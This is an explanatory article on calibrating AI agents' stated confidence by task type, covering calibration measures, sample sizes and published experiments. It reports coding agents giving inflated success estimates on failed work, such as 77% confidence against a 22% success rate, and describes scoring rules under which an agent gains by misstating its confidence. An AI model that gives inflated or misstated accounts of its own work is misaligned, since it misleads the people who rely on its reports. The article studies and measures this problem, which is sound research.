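# Calibration learning in AI agents: correcting overconfidence by task type from past outcomes

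## What does it mean for an agent to be calibrated on a type of task?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and seeing their results. A coding agent, for example, reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again. People who give work to an agent want to know how likely it is to succeed, and the simplest way to find out is to ask it for a probability. If the agent is *calibrated*, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it puts its chance of success at 80%.

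Most agents are not well calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 software tasks and asked them at several points to estimate their chance of success. One model, Gemini 3 Pro, gave an average estimate of 77% after finishing the work, but its success rate was 22%. The error also varies by type of task, so an agent can be overconfident on one type and underconfident on another. Calibration learning uses the agent's past outcomes to correct its estimates separately for each type.

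### Confidence, outcome and record

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as a chain of actions, observations and changes in its surroundings. For example, an agent that books flights asks for the customer's ID, looks things up in a database, perhaps asks about dates or budget, and then makes the reservation. The probability that such a run succeeds depends on events that haven't happened yet, including what the tools and the customer will do, so it differs from a model's confidence in a single answer. Kaddour and colleagues contrast knowing the capital of France with being able to fix a bug through a series of edits, commands and test runs.

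The *stated confidence* is the probability of success that the agent reports. The usual way to get it is to ask the agent for a number, and the alternative is to calculate it from token probabilities. A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each one. One method in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) averages these probabilities over everything the agent wrote in a run, except a final step that only submits the work. It then uses a curve fitted to past runs to convert the average into a probability of success. The method needs the curve because a high average shows only that the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote, which it can also do when writing a program that fails.

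Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities or the confidence number a model writes in its text is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions, and shows that the result can depend on the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. For agents, practical considerations matter more. Oh and colleagues point out that most leading models do not consistently provide token probabilities, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the people and programs relying on an agent generally see only its text. The written number therefore matters most in practice, and "stated confidence" without qualification refers to that number.

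The timing of the estimate also matters. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for it before the agent had taken any action, showing the agent only the task description. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked again after every tool call in one of their experiments, and once more after the agent had submitted its answer. Early and late estimates predict the same outcome from different information, and they can differ widely. In one case that Kaddour and colleagues report, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, and the reason given was a setting name that would be hard to find without outside documentation. An agent on the same model that had seen the finished code estimated 82%, but the code failed. A record that mixes early and late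 estimates would in effect combine two forecasters, and a correction fitted to it might suit neither.

The *outcome* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it did not. For much programming work, a set of tests determines the outcome. Other tasks need a judge. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used a language model as the judge and found that it agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases they checked. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues against scoring each step of a run as right or wrong, because long tasks can usually be completed in many ways, so "the correct next step" is not well defined. Hathidara instead gives every step of a failed attempt a 0, even if the step was sensible.

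An agent's *record* lists its tasks, the confidence it stated on each, and the outcomes. A single stated confidence means little without this record. Suvarna and colleagues compared two models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. On one of these tasks, both models predicted success with 88% probability. The larger model, GLM-5.2, succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while the smaller, Qwen3.5-9B, failed all 32.

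### Calibration, overall and within a type

Written out, an agent is calibrated if

P(success | confidence = c) = c

for every value c that it uses. In words: take all the tasks on which the agent gave the number c, and the share that succeeded is c. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, call this a minimal consistency condition, and it is indeed much weaker than asking for the right probability on each single task. The stronger demand runs into trouble quickly. The outcome of one particular task may already be settled by its details, in which case its "true" probability is 0 or 1. And nobody could learn the right number for every possible task without seeing every possible task. Calibration concerns groups of tasks that share a number, and one can count successes in a group.

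Hathidara's target lies between the two. At each step, the agent's confidence should equal the chance of eventual success given everything that has happened in the run so far. An agent that met this target would be calibrated, because the average chance of success across all the histories where it reports confidence c would be c. But a calibrated agent doesn't necessarily meet the target, since it may ignore most of its history.

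The idea of calibration comes from checking weather forecasts. Murphy (1998), in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts*, found odds and probabilities in forecasts more than 200 years old. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared the rain probabilities in 85 forecasts with how often it rained, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the very large sets of evaluated forecasts that resulted. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, cited evidence that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

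A *task type* is a group of tasks that share one correction, such as database migrations, in which the agent moves data from one structure or system to another. Calibration within types asks for the same condition as before, type by type:

P(success | confidence = c, type = t) = c

for every c and every t. (If the groups may overlap, the name for this is multicalibration.) An agent that satisfies the condition within each type also satisfies it overall, because the overall success rate at c is a weighted average of the rates within the types, and all of those equal c. But an agent can be calibrated overall and wrong on every type it works on.

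The *overconfidence gap* is an agent's mean stated confidence minus its success rate. It is positive when the agent's stated confidence is too high on average and negative when it is too low. Suppose an agent attempts 100 test-writing tasks (writing automatic checks for a piece of software) and 100 database migrations, and states 70% confidence on each. It succeeds on 90 of the test-writing tasks and 50 of the migrations.

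| Task type | Tasks | Mean stated confidence | Successes | Success rate | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-writing | 100 | 70% | 90 | 90% | −20 points |
| Database migrations | 100 | 70% | 50 | 50% | +20 points |
| All tasks | 200 | 70% | 140 | 70% | 0 |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration, but 70% was not a good guide for any task in the record. Someone who expects three in ten migrations to fail will see five fail. Someone who has a person check the tests because of a 30% risk is guarding against a risk of 10%. The zero in the bottom row also depends on the mix of work. If the next 200 tasks are 150 migrations and 50 test-writing tasks, and the agent's confidence and success rate on each type stay the same, it will succeed on 120 of them, or 60%, and the overall gap will be 10 points.

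The numbers are invented, but the pattern does occur, at least in question answering. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and got 79% right. They tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, but all except the smallest model were consistently underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension. Detommaso and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, with overconfidence about citations to the mathematical literature and underconfidence about the capitals of US states.

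A correction that ignores task type can make calibration worse on some types. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, fitted a single number that softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities, and applied it across four domains. Calibration error fell over the four domains combined but rose in some of them.

A task type must be defined by what is known before the task starts. Dawid sets a similar rule for checking a forecaster: the checker may pick almost any subset of days, as long as the decision to include a day uses only what was known the day before. Without that rule, one could select just the dry days and make any forecaster look bad. For an agent, "migrations of databases above a certain size" can be a task type, but "migrations that lost data" cannot, since nobody can put a task into that group until it is over. Dawid also warns that a forecaster who has corrected the overall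 numbers until they look right may still be off on subsets chosen by this rule, which applies directly to the example.

An agent can be miscalibrated on a type of task even when its mean confidence matches its success rate. If it gave 90% confidence on half of its migrations and 10% on the other half, and succeeded on half of each group, its mean confidence and success rate would both be 50%, but both confidence levels would be off by 40 points. Measures such as expected calibration error detect this by comparing confidence with success at each level of confidence.

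### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the agent in the example switched to giving 50% on every migration. It would be calibrated on migrations, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to entrust to it, because those about to fail would get the same number as the rest. The agent would lack *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates the tasks that succeed from the tasks that fail, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that the agent gave a random success higher confidence than a random failure. Dawid makes the same point about a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day, and so is well calibrated but can't help the public tell whether tomorrow is more likely to be rainy than any other day.

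Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate the two properties with a small example. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster gives 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. Foster and Hart describe forecasting as two jobs, sorting the days into bins and putting a label on each bin. A forecaster who gave 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones would have sorted perfectly and labelled badly. Bad labels are easy to correct from past outcomes. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, one replaces each 70% forecast with 40%. The same days stay in the bin, so the sorting is unchanged. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, penalizes both bad sorting and bad labels.

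Correcting confidence by task type does slightly more than relabel bins, because it also splits them. The agent that gave 70% on everything had a single bin and no discrimination. Correcting its numbers to 90% for test-writing and 50% for migrations helps distinguish successes from failures. If we draw one success and one failure at random from the 200 tasks, the success has the higher corrected confidence in 54% of such pairs and the lower in 6%, and the two are equal in 40%. But every migration still has the same number, so the correction can't identify which half will fail, and counting more outcomes by type won't change this. That information has to come from the agent's own numbers, if they vary in a useful way, or from some other sign in the task or the run.

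### Where a correction can sit

An agent that starts each task without seeing its record has not used that record to arrive at a forecast of, say, 70%, so correcting the forecast from past outcomes adds information. Dawid's objection to such corrections therefore has less force against today's agents than against his ideal forecaster, who makes a forecast each day knowing all earlier outcomes. If that forecaster's probabilities are coherent, they already take those outcomes into account, and changing 70% to 50% afterwards means holding two different probabilities for the same event on the same information. An agent's correction can be made in a formula outside the model, in the text the model reads, or in the model's weights.

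A formula outside the model can correct the agent's stated confidence. The simplest, from Foster and Hart, replaces each forecast with the average outcome on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. Applied separately to each task type, it would change the agent's next 70% to 90% for test-writing and to 50% for a migration. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to success. The formula may also use more than the stated number. Zhang and colleagues compute 48 features from the token probabilities of a whole run, such as how confidence shifts from step to step, and feed them to a small statistical model. None of these methods changes the agent itself, which will keep stating 70% and acting on it unless someone passes the corrected figure back.

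The record can instead go into the model's context, the text it reads while it works. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding jobs in a row, with a dollar gained for each success and lost for each failure, and kept the earlier offers, decisions and results in view. The model has to work out any correction itself, and it may not do so. In the running example, the context might include the line that 50 of the last 100 migrations succeeded, and we would then check whether the model's next estimate for a migration is closer to 50%.

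Training puts the correction into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Hathidara trains a small model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and makes part of the reward 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y the outcome. For a migration with an even chance of success, stating 70% earns 0.71 on average and stating 50% earns 0.75, so over many attempts the training favours stating the true probability. This requires access to the weights, which customers of a commercial model often do not have. Once trained, the model needs neither the formula nor the record of past outcomes, but new outcomes do not affect its stated confidence until someone trains it again.

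## How is miscalibration measured from an agent's record?

Suppose an agent varies its confidence from one database migration to the next, and its record holds 20 of them:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 100% | −10 points |
| 70% | 10 | 4 | 40% | +30 points |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 20% | +30 points |
| All (mean 70%) | 20 | 10 | 50% | +20 points |

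A *reliability diagram* plots this table, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis. Each confidence level is one point. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts a point below it. Here the point for 90% is slightly above the diagonal and the other two are well below. If an agent states many different confidence levels, evaluators usually group similar ones into bins and plot one point per bin.

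### Three measures on one small record

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of tasks behind each:

ECE = Σ (tasks in bin / all tasks) × |mean confidence in bin − success rate in bin|

For the migrations, this gives ¼ × 10 + ½ × 30 + ¼ × 30 = 25 points. The overall gap is only 20 points because gaps of opposite sign partly cancel. ECE uses only the size of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

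ECE depends on how the tasks are grouped into bins. It is 20 points with all 20 tasks in one bin, but 42 points with each task in its own bin, because each confidence is then compared with an outcome of exactly 0 or 1. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most popular choice is 15 bins of equal width.

The *Brier score* needs no bins, because it squares the error on each task separately. A success at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, a success at 70% adds 0.09, and a failure at 70% adds 0.49. At 50%, either outcome adds 0.25. The mean over the 20 migrations is 0.23. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets its best expected score by stating the true probability.

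Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommend reading the Brier score through a split that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps, here ¼ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.09 + ¼ × 0.09 = 0.07. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between the success rate at each confidence level and the overall rate of 50%. Here it is ¼ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.01 + ¼ × 0.09 = 0.09, and it lowers the score because spread in the success rates is useful. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and equals p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate, so here it is 0.25. The score is therefore 0.07 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.23.

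AUROC measures only discrimination. The record has 10 successes and 10 failures, which make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 66 pairs and the lower in 6, and they tie in 28. If each tie counts as half, AUROC is 0.80.

Two other sets of numbers for the same 20 tasks show what each measure misses:

| Confidence on the 20 migrations | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
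|---|---|---|---|
| As the agent stated it | 25 points | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Corrected to 100%, 40% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% on every task | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

ECE gives the corrected numbers and the constant 50% the same perfect mark. AUROC is the same before and after the correction, although the correction removed a 25-point error. The Brier score separates all three rows, and by this measure the agent's own numbers were barely better than stating 50% every time. (The correction looks better here than it would on new migrations, because its numbers come from the same outcomes that score it.)

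### How many outcomes does a task type need?

Twenty outcomes are too few to measure overconfidence precisely. With 10 successes in 20 attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 30% to 70%. The agent's mean confidence was 70%, so its true overconfidence on migrations could be anywhere from about 0 to 40 points.

The textbook interval is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n outcomes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method fails on small samples. The five migrations at 90% all succeeded, so their standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in simulations. The paper recommends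 a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula that allows for small samples. The Wilson interval for five successes in five attempts runs from 57% to 100%. The range of 30% to 70% above is also a Wilson interval.

Chance produces gaps between confidence and success rate even when an agent is perfectly calibrated. An agent that states 70% on 20 tasks, and has exactly a 70% chance on each, will succeed on 14 on average, but 12 or 16 would be unremarkable. Its average gap is about 8 points. Splitting the record into bins widens the average gap, because each bin has fewer outcomes and errors in different bins cannot cancel. For a perfectly calibrated agent that stated 90%, 70% and 50% as often as in the table, the average ECE would be about 13 points. The measured ECE of 25 points should therefore be compared with 13, not zero.

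Larger records have the same problem when there are many bins. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and consistently measured a substantial ECE on samples of 200 predictions in 15 bins. Using bins with equal numbers of predictions instead of equal widths reduced the bias, as did estimating the bias in each bin and subtracting it. The choice of measure can also change which correction formula is selected. Across ten classifiers, ordinary ECE led to the best of three formulas only three times, and a less biased version led to it seven times.

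The number of outcomes needed to detect a gap depends on the standard error. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence on every task of one type. We want an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate below 70%, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if the agent is calibrated.

| True overconfidence gap | Outcomes needed on that task type |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 45 |
| 10 points | about 170 |
| 5 points | about 680 |

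About 90 outcomes would narrow the 95% interval to 10 points either side, but a true gap of 10 points would then be detected only about half the time. Showing that the gap is 10 points larger on one task type than on another takes about 350 outcomes on each, because both estimates are uncertain. An agent that does three migrations a week would need more than a year to collect even 170 outcomes. For most task types, the record will therefore be too short to support an estimate by itself, which is why estimates are shrunk toward that of a larger group.

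AUROC depends heavily on the rarer outcome. Oh and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.58 for Kimi-K2.5's stated confidence on simulated telecom support tasks, but the model succeeded on 96.5% of them, so the figure depends on a handful of failures.

These calculations assume independent outcomes. Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, so 32 attempts at a single migration reveal much about that migration but little about migrations in general. *Clustered* standard errors widen the interval to account for this grouping, but Bowyer and colleagues found that these errors were also unreliable in small samples and preferred a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on data that include an agent benchmark and also finds that ignoring the grouping biases the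 estimates.

### Runs with many steps

An agent that states its confidence after every step records many confidence values but only one outcome per run. Twenty migrations of ten steps each produce 200 rows, but all ten rows from a run share the same outcome, 0 or 1. Treating the rows as independent would narrow the interval for the success rate from 30–70% to 43–57%, even though there are still only 20 outcomes. Lin and colleagues avoid this by randomly drawing whole runs from the record, with replacement, and recalculating the measure. They repeat this 2,000 times to see how much the measure varies. Hathidara, who resampled single steps in some experiments, warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow.

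Longer runs also get more weight when every step is a row. Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, but only 5.7% of its steps came from successful runs because failed runs lasted longer. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, which looks excellent for a constant guess. Over the first three steps, where 20% of the rows come from successful runs, a constant guess of 20% scores 0.16. Brier scores from different parts of a run can therefore be compared only if each is reported with the score of a constant guess for that part.

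When calibration is measured over all of an agent's steps together, underconfidence at some steps can hide overconfidence at others. Lin and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions by searching a set of documents, and at each step asked for the probability that its final answer would be right. On average, it was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points by the sixth. ECE over all steps together was 12.5 points, which shows neither how large the late error was nor that the error changed direction. A single correction curve fitted to all the steps reduced ECE to 2.8 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Few runs lasted long enough to reach the late steps, so the estimates there are rough, but the shift toward overconfidence appeared in every resampling of the runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, the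 agent was overconfident from the first step, and its overconfidence also grew. Reporting the signed gap between confidence and accuracy at each step, with the number of runs that reached that step, makes these errors visible.

A simpler approach reduces the confidences stated during each run to one number before measuring calibration. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) considers using the last confidence, the mean, or the lowest. For a run with confidences of 80%, 60%, 40% and 80%, these are 80%, 65% and 40%. The last suits a judgement about the finished work, while using the lowest assumes that a run is only as sound as its weakest step.

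The choice of which confidence value to score can change which agent appears better calibrated. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues compared a basic agent with one that uses Reflexion, a method for learning from earlier attempts, on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The basic agent was better calibrated when scored on the last value, with an ECE of 0.335 against 0.352, but Reflexion was better when scored on the lowest value, at 0.272 against 0.329. The lowest value can never exceed the mean or the last value, so using it reduces an overconfident agent's measured overconfidence whether or not the agent doubted the right steps.

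One can also multiply the steps' confidences to estimate the run's chance of success, if each confidence refers to the success of that step alone. But the product is right only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that both succeed when the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% is calibrated for each step, and the product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step needed tails instead, the product would still be 25%, but the run would never succeed.

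*Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, ICML 2026) argues that reducing a run's probabilities to one number can hide that they are badly scaled. A Brier score on the last value ignores every earlier value. Scoring the mean or the lowest value can reward an agent for misstating its confidence. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% at the start of a two-step run and then moves to either 90% or 10%. If it moves to 90%, an honest agent has a mean confidence of 70% and an expected Brier score of 0.13. Stating 100% at the second step would raise its mean to 75% and improve its expected score to 0.11. Under the lowest-value rule, the agent would gain by opening with 100%, because its second value would then always be the lowest and the only one scored.

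*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develops an alternative that applies a proper scoring rule to the agent's stated confidence at every step, then adds up the results with weights fixed in advance. The agent gets the best expected total only by stating the true probability at each step. The paper tests this on 201 simulated customer-service runs by Gemma 4 31B, whose stated confidences clustered around 90%, 95% and 100%. Correcting these with a fitted curve changed AUROC by only 0.01, about 0.3 standard errors, but improved the step-by-step score by about 43 standard errors.

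That contrast is partly due to the logarithmic rule they used, which puts no limit on the penalty when a run given 100% confidence fails. AUROC ignores scale by design, and ECE would normally register an error of this kind. Comparing the agent's confidence with a constant guess at the average success rate is more informative. Before the correction, the agent's confidence scored far worse than the constant guess. Afterwards it scored only 0.008 better, although its score had improved by 5.67 in total. The correction fixed the scale of the confidence numbers, but they contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

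Unfinished runs are another source of error. In the WebShop experiment by Raghu and colleagues, 145 of 308 usable runs reached the step limit before producing an outcome. These runs were about three times as long as the completed ones, yet the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. Measuring only the completed runs would drop 47% of the sample, and probably the harder part. If running out of steps counts as failure in practice, such a run should be recorded as 0. Otherwise its outcome is unknown, and scoring it requires an assumption about how it would have ended.

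### What does a high AUROC show?

An agent may be more confident at a step in a successful attempt than at a step in a failed one because the task was easy, the attempt was going well, or the step came earlier or later in the run. Hathidara calculates AUROC in four ways to separate these explanations. The values below are for the untrained 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, over all steps.

| Comparison | Which confidences it compares | Confusion it removes | AUROC |
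|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | None | 0.74 |
| Between tasks | Each task's mean confidence with that of other tasks | Differences among attempts at one task | 0.88 |
| Within a task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task | Task difficulty | 0.65 |
| Within a task, equal depth | The same step number in successful and failed attempts at the same task | Task difficulty and position in the run | 0.63 |

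The pooled value of 0.74 is lower than the 0.82 achieved by a rule that ignores the agent and ranks steps by their number alone, with earlier steps first. The rule works because late steps come mostly from long, failing attempts. It can't help decide whether to stop a run at step two, since every run has a step two. Over the first three steps, the rule scores 0.50, no better than guessing, while the agent's confidence still scores 0.69.

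Most of that early signal distinguishes between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. Over the first three steps, AUROC is 0.83 between tasks but only 0.61 within a task (interval 0.52 to 0.70). The signal could therefore help someone choose which tasks to give this agent, but would help much less in choosing which of two attempts at a task to abandon. Hathidara's training mainly improved the ranking of tasks.

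The within-task comparisons need several attempts at the same task with mixed results, and only 20 of the 128 tasks had them. A working agent usually attempts each task once, so its record supports only comparisons across tasks. For these, AUROC can mislead if it pools task types. In the example of 200 tasks, the corrected confidences of 90% for test-writing and 50% for migrations have an AUROC of 0.74 overall but 0.50 within each type, so a pooled AUROC should be reported with the AUROC for each type.

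### How the elicitation changes the result

The measured error also depends on how one obtains the confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four question sets and calculated each answer's token probabilities with different text before it. The answer, its stated confidence and its grade stayed the same. The average token-based confidence was 15% when the answer followed the bare question and 73% when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

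Changing the context changed whether stated or token-based confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The gap in ECE between the two methods changed by 0.287 on average, about as much as the gap itself (0.304). The AUROC of token-based confidence also rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the context affected how confidence ranked the answers as well as how high it was.

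Stated confidence also depended on the form of the answer. In a separate test, Kim and Kang gave the model an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct. On one question set, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form raised stated confidence by 11 points. Replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 6 points across the question sets.

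Stricter grading increases measured overconfidence if stated confidence stays the same. On three of the question sets, requiring an exact match with the reference answer lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, which would add 11 points to the overconfidence gap. Stricter tests would have the same effect for a coding agent. Changing the formula for expected calibration error made much less difference, at most 0.027 on average, but each combination had more than 700 answers. The choice of bins matters far more in a record of 20.

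These experiments used short factual questions and mostly small models, so the size of the effect for agents is still unknown. However, storing the exact prompt and grading rule with every entry in the record is an easy precaution. If either changes halfway through, the overconfidence gap can move by ten points or more even though the agent and its tasks stay the same.

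## How overconfident are today's agents, on which tasks, and why?

Agents built on the leading models of late 2025 overestimated their success rate on difficult software tasks by 34 to 55 percentage points, even when they could inspect the finished work. On easy questions, models often underestimate their success rate. Success rates and confidence change with each generation of models, so each figure applies only to the models and tasks tested.

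### Coding agents before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues randomly selected their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average task requires changing 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a separate agent on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, this estimating agent could read the task and the project's files but could not run or change any code. After the attempt, it could also read the finished change. In a variant of the later estimate, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving a number.

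| Model | Success rate | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All nine averages are far too high. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate before starting work was 99%, which left almost no room to rank the tasks by difficulty. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates on successful tasks were below 30%.

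The estimates also did little to separate successes from failures. These are the AUROCs, with the 95% intervals that the paper gives:

| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

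For all three models, AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for those made in the ordinary review afterwards, although the agent had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because no single difference is statistically significant and chance alone would produce three differences in this direction one time in eight.

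Asking reviewers for bugs instead of a verdict lowered their confidence by 12 to 15 points. In one case, an agent failed to make a missing book identifier appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and was 85% confident that the change worked. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would still drop the identifier, and was 25% confident.

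Such cases suggest that the prompt makes the agent check more carefully, but general pessimism could also lower the average. Pessimism seems to explain the drop for GPT-5.2-Codex, whose confidence fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. A formula fitted to past outcomes can make the same adjustment without another review. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, 16 against 8 for Claude Opus 4.5), as expected if the reviewer is finding real faults. With so few successes, however, chance could explain both differences. The bug hunt also cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per task against $0.23.

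Asking several models to predict success can't replace checking actual outcomes. Before work began, all three models fell on the same side of 50% in their estimates for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions of success or failure were right.

Barkan and colleagues measured confidence before much smaller tasks, 1,140 Python exercises from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The prompt told each model not to solve the exercise yet and warned that failing after a confident prediction would have very bad consequences. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested, all from 2024 and 2025, still overestimated its success rate. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, but not among the Llama or GPT models. Most models did better than chance at ranking the exercises by how likely they were to solve them. The experiment ran without hidden reasoning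 because a model might otherwise solve a short exercise before giving its estimate.

### Does confidence rise or fall during the work?

Kaddour and colleagues also had the estimating agent read unfinished runs at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. Its mean confidence fell steadily as the runs progressed, then jumped once the work was complete.

| Model | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After the work | Success rate |
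|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident by 10 points 75% of the way through its runs. Drops in its confidence were a poor warning of failure, because they were slightly larger on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). In general, average confidence on successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points throughout.

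Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend for several models. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark of software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Kaddour and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
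|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | A separate agent that reads the run | The working agent |
| When | At three fixed fractions of the run | After every tool call, up to 70 |
| What the prompt asks | Whether the approach is sound and shows signs of confusion, then a probability | The chance of fixing the issue with the remaining tool calls |
| Tasks | 100 from SWE-bench Pro | 499 from SWE-bench Verified |
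| Models | Three from late 2025 | Ten from 2024 and 2025 |

The estimating agent's role and prompt seem the most likely explanation. A reviewer looking for signs of confusion in a half-finished run will usually find some, and may count the missing work against the agent. That would fit the jump in Claude Opus 4.5's confidence from 17% to 61% once it had a complete change to read. A working agent can see its own reasons for each step and its earlier estimates. The search agents that Lin and colleagues tested also rated themselves and also became more overconfident, though only the longer runs reached the late steps. Barkan and colleagues avoided that problem by carrying a finished run's last estimate forward, so that every step's average covers all the tasks. But neither experiment changed the role, the prompt or the tasks separately, so the explanation is still a guess.

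The larger experiment also weakens the idea that agents judge better with less information. For four of the ten models, AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC improved at first and then dropped as confidence on the failures caught up. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the submitted answer. Barkan and colleagues were surprised that models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

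### Hard tasks and easy tasks

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. To test for this effect in language models, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a set of questions with exactly controllable difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability.

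The 11 models were from 2024 and 2025. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. They were overconfident by 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by 12 on the easiest.

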